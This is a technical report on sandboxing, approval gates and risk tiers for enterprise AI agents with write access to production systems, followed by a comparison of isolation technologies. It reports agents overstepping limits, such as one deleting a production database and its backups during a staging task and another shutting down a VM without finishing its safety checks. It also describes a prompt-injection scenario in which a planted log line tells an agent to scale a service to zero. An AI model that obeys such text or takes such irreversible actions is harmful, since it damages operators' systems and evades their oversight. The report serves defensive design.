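# Sandboxed Execution for High-Risk Enterprise AI Agents with Write Access to Production Systems

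## What a sandbox contains when an agent can write to production

Sandboxed execution means running a program in an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials it can reach. Engineers have long used sandboxes for untrusted code and now use them for AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing tools, running them and reading the results. Many companies connect agents to production systems, which are the live databases, cloud accounts and business applications that they and their customers depend on. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) describes systems that write to databases and set off further automated processes, increasingly with no person involved. A sandbox limits what an agent's code can do to the machine it runs on, but it does much less to limit changes the agent has permission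 to make elsewhere.

### The loop, the harness and the tools

The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent's loop, supplies the tools and applies the operator's policy. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one command, query or API operation. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends it to the model again. This continues until the model replies without a tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

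The model only produces text. The harness, or a service behind it, turns that text into actions, so an engineer who wants to be able to block an action has to do it there. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's hosted agent service, in which the harness calls the sandbox as it calls any other tool. The sandbox is usually only one of several places where the agent can act.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines, and identifies the features of the agent loop that matter for security. Every tool's output goes back into the model's context (the text it works from), so it can influence the model's next choice. The agent picks its tools and their arguments as it goes, so nobody can review its behaviour beforehand as they would a script. Many agents also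 keep a memory between sessions, where a bad instruction can persist.

### What write access means

A production write is any action that creates, changes or deletes state in a production system. In a database, read access lets an agent run queries, while write access lets it insert, change and delete rows and, with broader permissions, delete whole tables.

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems, is an example of an agent that can write to a cloud account. Microsoft's documentation divides the agent's commands into reads, such as listing web applications or virtual machines, and writes, such as restarting an application, resizing a machine or creating a role assignment. Creating a role assignment gives someone a permission, so a write can change who can make further writes.

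In a Kubernetes cluster, the read verbs are get, list and watch. The write verbs create, update and delete workloads or change how many copies of a service run, and an agent can set that number to zero. Some reads are dangerous too. Podala Narasimha gives agents no access to the cluster's stored secrets, because an agent that can read them can use them directly to gain greater privileges.

Writes to a business application can have financial or legal effect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can modify contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs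 as those of a trusted agent.

### A repair, step by step

Microsoft's documentation gives an example of a small repair by Azure SRE Agent. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on the prod-api service. The agent queries the monitoring system, finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, confirms that nobody has deployed new code recently, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same problem before. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves, and memory use falls to 42%.

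Suppose the agent also writes a script to search the logs, keeps its findings in a scratch file, and tries to delete a storage volume when it finds that a disk is full.

| Step | Where the effect falls | What the sandbox limits |
|---|---|---|
| Query metrics and logs | Production state stays the same, but outside text comes back to the agent | Which destinations the query can reach |
| Run a script over the logs | Inside the sandbox | The files, processes and network open to the script |
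| Edit a scratch file | Inside the sandbox | Where the agent can save the file |
| Restart the service | In production | Nothing, once the agent has permission and a route |
| Delete the storage volume | In production | Nothing, once the agent has permission and a route |

According to Microsoft's security overview, the product runs scripts, shell commands and file operations in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Other products use containers, which share the host's kernel. The model's reasoning runs elsewhere, a separate service holds the credentials, and a proxy handles all outbound traffic. Each tool call starts a fresh process, which ends with the call. A script that crashes or fills its disk therefore damages a disposable environment.

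The restart command may begin in that same microVM, but the request then passes through the proxy with a valid token, and Azure carries it out. Destroying the sandbox a minute later removes the scratch file but does not undo the restart, and it would not have restored the volume if the deletion had gone through. Stronger isolation between the microVM and its host would not change this, because the sandbox is designed to let such requests through so that the agent can repair services by restarting them.

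A sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that sandboxing works only if it mediates every relevant effect. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. A reviewer of a "sandboxed" product therefore has to ask which of its tools the sandbox covers.

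The production write therefore needs separate controls, beginning with the credential. Microsoft's documentation warns that if a customer gives Azure SRE Agent the Contributor role over a group of resources, the agent can manage everything in the group. A custom role can confine it to named actions. But permission to restart services doesn't establish that this service should restart now, so something has to check the write itself. In Azure SRE Agent, a "run mode", set independently of permissions, determines whether the agent must ask before acting. In review mode, a person must approve the restart of prod-api. The product blocks delete commands in every mode, so the attempt to delete the volume would fail there. A harmful write may still get past both controls, and the company then depends on recovery, which for a deleted volume requires a copy made in advance.

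### Error, injection and the untrusted model

An agent can do harm simply by being wrong. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, the repair agent keeps restarting a service when the real fault is in a database the service depends on, and each restart makes the outage worse. He considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. Similarly, Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026) that the failures that led his team to redesign Azure SRE Agent came from normal agent behaviour. In one, the agent shut down a virtual machine without completing its safety checks.

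The other source of harm is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. The repair agent's job includes reading logs that other people's programs write to. Podala Narasimha imagines an attacker who controls one program in the cluster and has it log an instruction for any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model does not separate data from instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data and instructions apart whatever the attacker types. A language model instead predicts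 the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the operator's and the attacker's. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix.

Newer models resist injection far better. The technology news site The Decoder reported that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent reading logs. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022,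 accepts that the training appears effective but still would not deploy a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

That reading seems right. The test results are good evidence that successful injections will become rarer. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who can write to a log as often as he likes, and they don't measure how much damage one successful injection would do.

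Designers of these systems therefore often start from the premise that the model is not a security boundary. Podala Narasimha assumes that, after a successful injection, the attacker chooses every later tool call and its arguments, and requires each control to hold even then. Pirch and colleagues argue that the software running an agent should treat the model as wholly untrusted, just as an operating system kernel protects the machine no matter what its users do. This approach also has a practical advantage because, as Mehta observes, a hallucinated command and an injected one are identical by the time they execute. A rule against scaling the checkout service to zero stops both without anyone having to determine the cause.

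Applied crudely, the premise leads a company to require a person to approve every action. Mehta objects that this person is then still operating the system one click at a time. He would put the limits where the agent cannot alter them and let it work freely within them. Even with well-placed limits, Podala Narasimha concedes, a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot ensure that a permitted action is wise. Whoever controls the repair agent can do anything the agent is allowed to do, including restarting a healthy service at the busiest hour.

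### Privilege, blast radius and "high-risk"

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could cause. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius has grown as agents have gained capabilities and access. By this reasoning, a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to production.

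Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires, is the oldest way to shrink the blast radius. For the repair agent, this could mean permission to restart prod-api and nothing else. Microsoft advises customers to start with a single resource and grant access across a whole subscription only for development and testing.

Even an agent with least privilege can use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to act with the program's own authority. An employee with no right to restart prod-api might ask the repair agent to do it, and the agent, which has the right, might comply. An outsider can achieve the same with a malicious log line. Programmers can fix the classical form of this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to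 plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the repair agent's right to restart anything as soon as it read a log that outsiders can influence, and it often needs such logs to find the fault.

In this report, a high-risk agent is one whose error or hijacking could cause costly or irreversible harm. This definition is separate from the EU AI Act's legal category of the same name. Risk depends more on what the agent can access than on which model it uses. Azure SRE Agent can only read by default, and Microsoft's customers must explicitly grant it any further permissions. The same agent on the same model becomes high-risk if it is given write permission over the resources behind a payment system. Risk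 also varies among the actions an agent is permitted to take. A restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, according to Microsoft's sample approval request, while a deleted volume may be unrecoverable. Organisations therefore sort both agents and actions into risk tiers.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Some companies already use them for much riskier work. Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

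## Assigning a risk tier to the agent and its actions

A risk tier is a class of agents or actions that share a fixed set of controls. An organisation that assigns tiers before deployment does not have to decide during an outage whether its agent may restart a service or delete a disk. Government agencies, companies and researchers have published several tiering schemes. These largely agree about what makes an action risky, but differ on whether to assign tiers to agents, tool calls or sessions, and on whether an agent should ever delete production data.

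### Impact, likelihood and reversibility

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advised organisations to classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. For the repair agent in the earlier example, a needless restart would be likely but minor, while mistakenly deleting a volume would be rarer but far more serious.

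Under this classification, the agencies say a person should approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, before the agent takes them. Requests to delete logs should also wait for a person's review. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could classify its own action as harmless.

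The guidance also distinguishes agents by risk. It recommends placing high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs. In one of its hypothetical cases, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that a customer-support agent uses, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate networks and credentials would make that move harder. But the agencies define no risk levels and give no scoring method, so each organisation has to decide which agents count as high-risk.

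The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives reviewers more factors to consider. Impact depends on how much error the business process tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can access, whether it can write or only read, and how easily someone can reverse its changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and system, and exposure to outside content. IMDA also notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An administrator can restore the database row that recorded a sale, but the customer may still hold the company to the sale.

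Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version of the framework in January 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

The new version includes an example from Dayos, a business-software company that replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to the data mappings between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production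 deployments and changes to security or permissions.

The third question is a useful addition, because an approval step protects nothing if nobody has time to read the requests. The tiers also overlap. Granting an access request changes someone's permissions, yet access requests are in the lowest tier and permission modifications are in the highest. Dayos treats everything in its lowest tier as fully reversible, but if the agent grants access by mistake, revoking it does not undo what the person has already read or copied.

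### A matrix of actions and environments

Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design is the most detailed published scheme for infrastructure agents. It sets the control according to the kind of action and the environment in which the action takes effect. It distinguishes three environments: development, where engineers build and try out software; staging, a copy of the live system for final tests; and production.

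| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (pull request or dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews and merges the pull request |
| Act (change the system directly) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

A pull request is a proposed change to the files in a code repository, and it takes effect only when someone merges it. In this design, the repository also holds the cluster's configuration, and a separate program applies whatever people merge. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" alternative to every tool that changes the system directly. Most repairs would then go through review and leave a history that engineers can use to reverse them. He concedes that a hijacked agent could still submit a subtly harmful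 pull request, and stopping it would depend entirely on the quality of the review.

A single independent researcher proposed this matrix and evaluated it by reasoning through attack scenarios. He reports no measurements, so nobody knows yet how often the matrix would stop a harmful action or delay a necessary one.

His sample code also shows how a table of tiers can differ from the rules that enforce it. The matrix denies deletion in production through an admission rule, a check that the cluster runs on each request before accepting it. The sample rule blocks agents from deleting two kinds of running workload but does not cover storage volumes, so a team that copied it unchanged would depend on the agent's other permissions to stop a volume deletion. In development, the sample is stricter than the matrix because it blocks deletion of those workloads even with approval. He presents the code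 as illustrative, and a team adopting the matrix would have to check that every cell has a working rule for every type of resource.

### Tiers for agents, roles and sessions

A matrix like this depends on the system distinguishing one tool call from another, which systems often don't do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. In such a system, the most dangerous tool effectively determines the agent's tier.

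The simplest approach is to give each agent one tier with a fixed list of tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) does this for coding agents. Its tiers range from read-only agents that explore and review code to agents with shell access for deployment or general programming. In between are "scribes", which may write only to listed paths. A misconfigured agent causes an error at installation and never starts. A reviewer can therefore check the whole configuration before any agent runs.

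The drawback is that a deployment agent has the same privileges when it reads a file as when it releases software. Also, the path check applies only to scribes. For an operations agent that manages code repositories, the scheme adds prohibitions to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A successful prompt injection could override these prohibitions, so they are less reliable than the tool list.

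Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, attach the tier to the action instead. Their survey describes three levels:

- The read-only tier covers browsing a repository, searching it and analysing logs.
- The sandbox-edit tier covers changing files, running tests and installing temporary software inside an isolated workspace.
- The full-access tier covers network access, credentials, deployment commands, publishing software packages, destructive file operations and rewriting a repository's history.

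A person must approve every action in the full-access tier, because these actions can have effects outside the sandbox. This dividing line is clear but coarse. Downloading a public document and deploying to production both need network access, so both would wait for a person. A team that applied the tiers literally would request a great many approvals. The survey does not separately address actions that are too dangerous to approve at all.

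An agent's role can also determine its risk tier. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) is a guide to plan-then-execute agents, which write a complete plan before acting. Any agent in the "CodeExecutor" role runs in a Docker container, and each step of the plan can use only the tools granted for it. In high-risk fields such as medicine, finance and industrial control, an expert approves the plan before execution begins. This limits what a later injection can do, because an agent that reads a malicious log line halfway through still has to follow the approved plan. The guide acknowledges that if the expert approves a flawed plan, the result will be wrong even if the agent executes it perfectly. The method also suits fault-finding poorly, because a repair agent often cannot know what to do until it has read the logs.

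Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to a session, the period in which an agent works from one continuous context. It considers whether the agent can do each of three things:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change state or communicate externally

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The most damaging attacks require all three, because the attacker has to get an instruction into the context, reach something valuable and then cause an effect.

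The repair agent has all three properties because it reads logs that outsiders can influence, has access to a production service, and can restart that service. Meta would therefore require supervision, but might not if the first property were removed. In one of Meta's hypothetical examples, an internal coding agent changes production systems with few human interventions, provided that a filter admits only data from authors the company trusts and people review material that the filter wrongly blocks.

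Podala Narasimha's matrix would still require approval for that agent's direct changes to production. The schemes differ because Meta's rule addresses prompt injection, and Meta says the rule does not solve other problems, such as agent mistakes and excessive privileges. The agent at Microsoft that shut down a virtual machine before finishing its safety checks did so without being attacked. A company that adopted only the Rule of Two could leave a similar agent unsupervised if its inputs were clean.

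### What triggers a sandbox, an approval or a refusal

The published texts support parts of a simple reading of these schemes, in which code execution or untrusted input calls for a sandbox, a production write calls for approval, and a deletion calls for refusal.

| Scheme | When it calls for a sandbox | When a person must approve | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | As a general precaution and for testing | High-impact actions, including deletion of critical records | Whatever the organisation puts on its deny lists |
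| IMDA | High-risk tasks such as code execution | High-stakes or irreversible actions, including permanent deletion | No general category; Dayos bars its agent from production deployments |
| Podala Narasimha | Running code that the agent generates | Direct changes in production; deletion elsewhere | Deletion in production; scaling a service to zero |
| Fu and colleagues | Local edits and test runs | Every full-access action | No separate category |
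| *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* | Any agent in the code-execution role | Plans in high-risk fields | Tools outside the current step |
| Meta | As one way to withhold sensitive access | Sessions with all three properties | No separate category |

Code execution is the trigger most firmly linked to sandboxing. Podala Narasimha calls for running generated code in an isolated, short-lived environment with no credentials, wherever the agent's other actions fall in the matrix. Untrusted input alone is less often a trigger. Meta gives the example of a research agent that browses the open web in a restrictive sandbox without saved logins, so that a successful prompt injection can't reach anything valuable.

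Whether an action needs approval usually depends on more than whether it writes to production. The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA use the action's stakes and reversibility, criteria that would cover an email to a customer even if no database changed. Only Podala Narasimha treats a direct change in production as enough by itself to require approval.

Only a minority of the frameworks recommend refusing deletion, but Azure SRE Agent, a shipping product, blocks delete commands in every mode. The argument for allowing deletion with human approval is that companies have legitimate reasons to delete things, and a person can judge each case. But approvers get tired and make mistakes, and a mistaken deletion may be irreversible. Refusal seems the better default for a repair agent because repairs seldom require deleting stored data, and an engineer can still do it by hand. It would make less sense for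 an agent whose job is to remove expired records.

None of the schemes sets a general numerical threshold, such as a sum of money, a number of affected customers or a length of downtime, above which an action moves up a tier. The Rule of Two counts properties but does not measure how much damage an action could do. Podala Narasimha recommends caps on tool calls, changes and spending without proposing figures. IMDA's example of requiring approval for payments above a "predefined amount" leaves the amount to the organisation. In another IMDA case, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the company declares a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Hardware controls then block any payment outside the limits.

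A universal figure would be hard to justify, because ten minutes of downtime does far more harm to a payment processor than to an internal wiki. But without one, two companies can claim to follow the same guidance while giving their agents very different amounts of freedom.

A forthcoming standard may reduce that variation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Each overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular use. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". At that date, NIST listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases and was still developing the overlays for them, so organisations could not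 yet adopt them. It had released an annotated outline only for predictive AI, in January.

The Australian Signals Directorate lists the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, from the security organisation OWASP, as a resource. Podala Narasimha drew on it for his ten classes of threat, which include tool misuse, runaway actions and the poisoning of an agent's memory. A list of threats helps a reviewer think of ways an action could go wrong, but it does not assign the action a tier, so a company would use it alongside one of the schemes above.

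### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that most agent actions are not irreversible, which suggests that an approval rule based on reversibility would not interrupt agents constantly. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the sampled calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement, and 73% appeared to have a person involved.

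This supports reserving the strictest controls for a small class of actions, but the figure is weak evidence about any particular agent with write access to production. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and because each call was counted separately, long series of file edits weigh heavily. Claude could not tell real actions from tests, and it often reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The data covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and the company expected riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common.

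The average also obscures the cases that matter most here. Anthropic's researchers grouped similar calls and had Claude score each for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, one of the higher scores, although a company can usually reverse a deployment. Reversibility is therefore a poor measure of impact. For example, every action in a restart loop is recoverable, but the loop can still keep a service down for an hour.

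### Four actions by the same agent

Suppose the repair agent is investigating high memory use on prod-api, this time in a Kubernetes cluster. It reads the service's logs, opens a pull request to raise the memory limit, asks to restart the service, and tries to delete a full storage volume.

Reading the log falls under "observe", so the agent can do it automatically under Podala Narasimha's matrix, even in production. Under Meta's approach, however, the read affects the later restart because it brings untrusted input into the session. Logs can also contain passwords or customer data, which the tool should remove before the text reaches the model. If the agent writes a script to search the log, it should run that script in a sandbox.

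The pull request counts as a proposal and also goes ahead automatically. Fu and colleagues' tiers would require a person to approve it first, because opening a pull request on a hosted repository requires network access and a credential. The matrix relies on someone reviewing the change before merging it, but some teams configure repositories to merge changes automatically once their tests pass. A pull request to such a repository can lead to a production write that nobody has reviewed, so the team should tier it as a production write.

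The restart is a direct change. It needs approval in production, a notification in staging and neither in development. The Five Eyes guidance also lists system resets among the actions that warrant a human checkpoint. In Podala Narasimha's example of a checkout service, the gateway between the agent and its tools holds the restart until an on-call engineer approves that exact call.

The matrix would block the volume deletion in production and require a person's approval for it in development or staging. The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA would send it to a person for approval even in production. Their emphasis on reversibility also allows backups to be considered, since a volume with a recent copy stored elsewhere poses less risk than one without. The matrix doesn't take backups into account, so the agent's operators don't have to establish during an incident whether the backup works.

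So one agent is subject to four sets of controls during a single task. If the company gave the whole agent one tier, it would have to either delay every log read or let the agent make direct changes unsupervised.

### Tiering by what the credential can reach

The example assumes that everyone knows which environment an action will affect. An engineer might ask the agent to free some disk space in staging, and the company might apply its staging rules based on that description. But the cloud service checks whether the credential permits the operation on the volume named in the call, regardless of the task description. If the same credential also covers production, one wrong identifier can lead the agent to delete live data under the looser staging rules. At the software company PocketOS, an agent working on a staging task deleted the production database and its backups.

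The tier should therefore follow the most sensitive system that the agent's credentials can change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Tencent applies a similar idea in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that IMDA describes. Users can allow routine file edits more freely in a prototype project with no production credentials, while projects with access to secrets, production infrastructure or deployment pipelines warrant stricter approval. Pipelines matter because an agent with no direct access to production may still be able to start a program that has it.

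An automated check that relies on names can also be wrong. Podala Narasimha's sample gateway policy treats a namespace (a named division of the cluster) as production if its name begins with "prod-". The sample is safe in one respect, because it refuses restarts in all other namespaces. A company that extended it to allow automatic restarts in development would lose that protection. A live service in a namespace called "payments" could then restart without approval, because someone had not followed the naming convention.

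The credential's reach can also grow after the company assigns the tier. The Five Eyes agencies warn of permissions that accumulate over time and of systems that check them only at startup. An agent that started in staging may later receive a shared token because a task kept failing without it, or may find another token in a file it is allowed to read. Either token increases the agent's blast radius without changing its assigned tier. The staging tier is valid only if the agent runs with credentials that production will reject and can reach no others.

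## Choosing where the agent's code runs

A company that sandboxes its agent's code has to decide how strongly to separate the code from the host (the machine it runs on) and whether to run the harness inside or outside the sandbox.

The strength of the separation depends mostly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs use these through requests to the kernel, called system calls. The available technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

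### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The lightest option runs the program as an ordinary process on the host and uses the kernel to block some of its requests. On Linux, Landlock limits the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a sandbox for commands that agents run on developers' machines, and it needs no administrator rights. A small supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact.

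Sandlock adds very little overhead. On a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 processor and 8 GB of memory, it added about 5 ms to a trivial command. Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The in-memory database Redis handled as many requests under Sandlock as with no sandbox, but only about 76% as many under Docker. When the supervisor had to check each network message, the time for a small round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters next to the time a language model call takes.

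The process still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. A mistake in the rules can also let the process read files it shouldn't. Sandlock limits memory by counting what the program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code but weaker than the kernel's own limits against code that tries to exhaust the machine. They leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a microVM where hostile programs from different customers share a host. An operations agent is close to that case if it runs scripts influenced by outsiders' log entries on a server it shares with other teams.

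### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, processes and network, and limits how much memory and processor time they can use. Because containers share the host's kernel, a single kernel vulnerability can compromise every customer on the same server, as *Aquifer* (2026) points out.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself, so an attacker with a flaw in the host's kernel has to get past gVisor first. But gVisor still relies on the host's operating system, and for that reason *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a virtual machine. It also lacks some system calls, so it supports fewer programs than Docker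 does.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among virtual ones, controls the virtual machine's access to the hardware. Kata Containers runs containers in lightweight virtual machines. Firecracker creates microVMs that have only a few emulated devices, which leaves an attacker less code to search for flaws. In either system, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the software that manages the virtual machine, to reach the host.

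However, Kata and Firecracker commonly use KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor. Moore and Zenla (2025) note in *Goldilocks Isolation* that an operator who uses KVM therefore has to trust the host's whole kernel, and they cite published attacks on both Kata and Firecracker.

Virtual machines also need hardware support. Moore and Zenla explain that microVMs can run on bare-metal hosts, meaning physical servers rented whole, or on cloud machines whose provider allows one virtual machine inside another. Where the provider doesn't allow this, the difference in price can be large. Moore and Zenla put the cheapest bare-metal server on Amazon's cloud at more than $4 an hour and the smallest ordinary instance at less than one cent, although the two differ greatly in power. The Chinese technology company Tencent chose gVisor for its agent sandboxes partly because gVisor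 runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines, though its account, published by gVisor (2026), overstates the contrast by saying that microVMs must run on bare metal.

### What each boundary costs

The start-up times in this table, except for process restrictions, come from Moore and Zenla, who timed Docker, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker on the same server, with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. They averaged five runs and had already downloaded the container images (the packaged files from which containers start).

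| Option | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Start-up time | Effect on running speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | The whole host | About 5 ms added (Wang and Zheng) | None measurable for Redis |
| Docker container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | 0.57 s | Little for calculation; Redis about 24% slower (Wang and Zheng) |
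| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind gVisor's own | The host, if both kernels fail | 0.68 s | Little for calculation; system calls, files and network slower |
| Kata Containers | The hardware and hypervisor | One virtual machine, unless the hypervisor layer also fails | 1.9 s | Little for calculation; slower at compiling a kernel |
| Firecracker | The hardware and hypervisor | One virtual machine, unless the hypervisor layer also fails | 2.4 s | Half of Docker's calculation speed in this set-up |

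Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a rival hypervisor, but they report some results unfavorable to it. One of Edera's two modes was the slowest to start, at 2.5 seconds. The small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Docker took 0.57 seconds when the server ran KVM and 0.38 seconds when it ran Edera's hypervisor, a bigger gap than the one between Docker and gVisor. Moore and Zenla attribute Firecracker's slow calculation to the software they used to manage it, which probably made poor use of the four processors they assigned.

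Other publications report a much shorter start-up time for Firecracker. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives each agent job its own microVM, puts it in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Wang and Zheng list about 100 ms for Firecracker and 300 ms for Docker, whereas Moore and Zenla found Docker faster. Much of the disagreement arises because the sources time different things. The lower Firecracker figures cover booting the virtual machine, while Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container. Similarly, *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports about 65 ms for runc, the low-level program that creates containers, without the rest of Docker. A buyer comparing products should ask for the time until the agent's first command can run.

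How much a sandbox slows down running code depends on what the code does. gVisor runs ordinary calculations directly on the processor, and its *Performance Guide* attributes the slowdown mainly to system calls, networking and file operations. Most of the guide's benchmarks use an older, slower method of intercepting system calls, so they overstate the slowdown a current user would see. Even with the newer default method, Moore and Zenla found that a small web server took 220 ms to answer 10,000 requests under gVisor, compared with 15 ms under Docker.

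The overhead of gVisor is a weak reason to settle for a plain container when an agent mostly queries services and waits for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run under gVisor on Kubernetes. There, gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower, but each model call took 500 to 3,000 ms. Measuring the overhead before choosing makes more sense for an agent that compiles software all day.

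Stronger isolation can also stop familiar tools from working. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what a user could do in five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel's developers wrote the tests, and they caution that some of the lower-scoring products serve different purposes.

### Start-up time in a working agent

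Start-up time matters more when the agent needs new sandboxes often. Suppose the repair agent makes 100 tool calls during an incident. At Moore and Zenla's start-up times, a new Firecracker container for every call would add about four minutes, and a new Docker container about one minute. A single Firecracker container for the whole incident would add 2.4 seconds. A company can therefore put a strong boundary around a session more easily than around each command.

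Loading software can take longer than creating the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed the start of a container from an image that held three common Python packages for data analysis and machine learning. The host had to fetch the whole image over a 1 Gbit/s link. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages. A sandbox restored from a saved copy that had already loaded one of the packages was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Some other systems restore saved copies more slowly. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports restore times of 0.425 seconds for E2B, a sandbox service based on Firecracker, and 0.644 seconds for a similar system called CubeSandbox.

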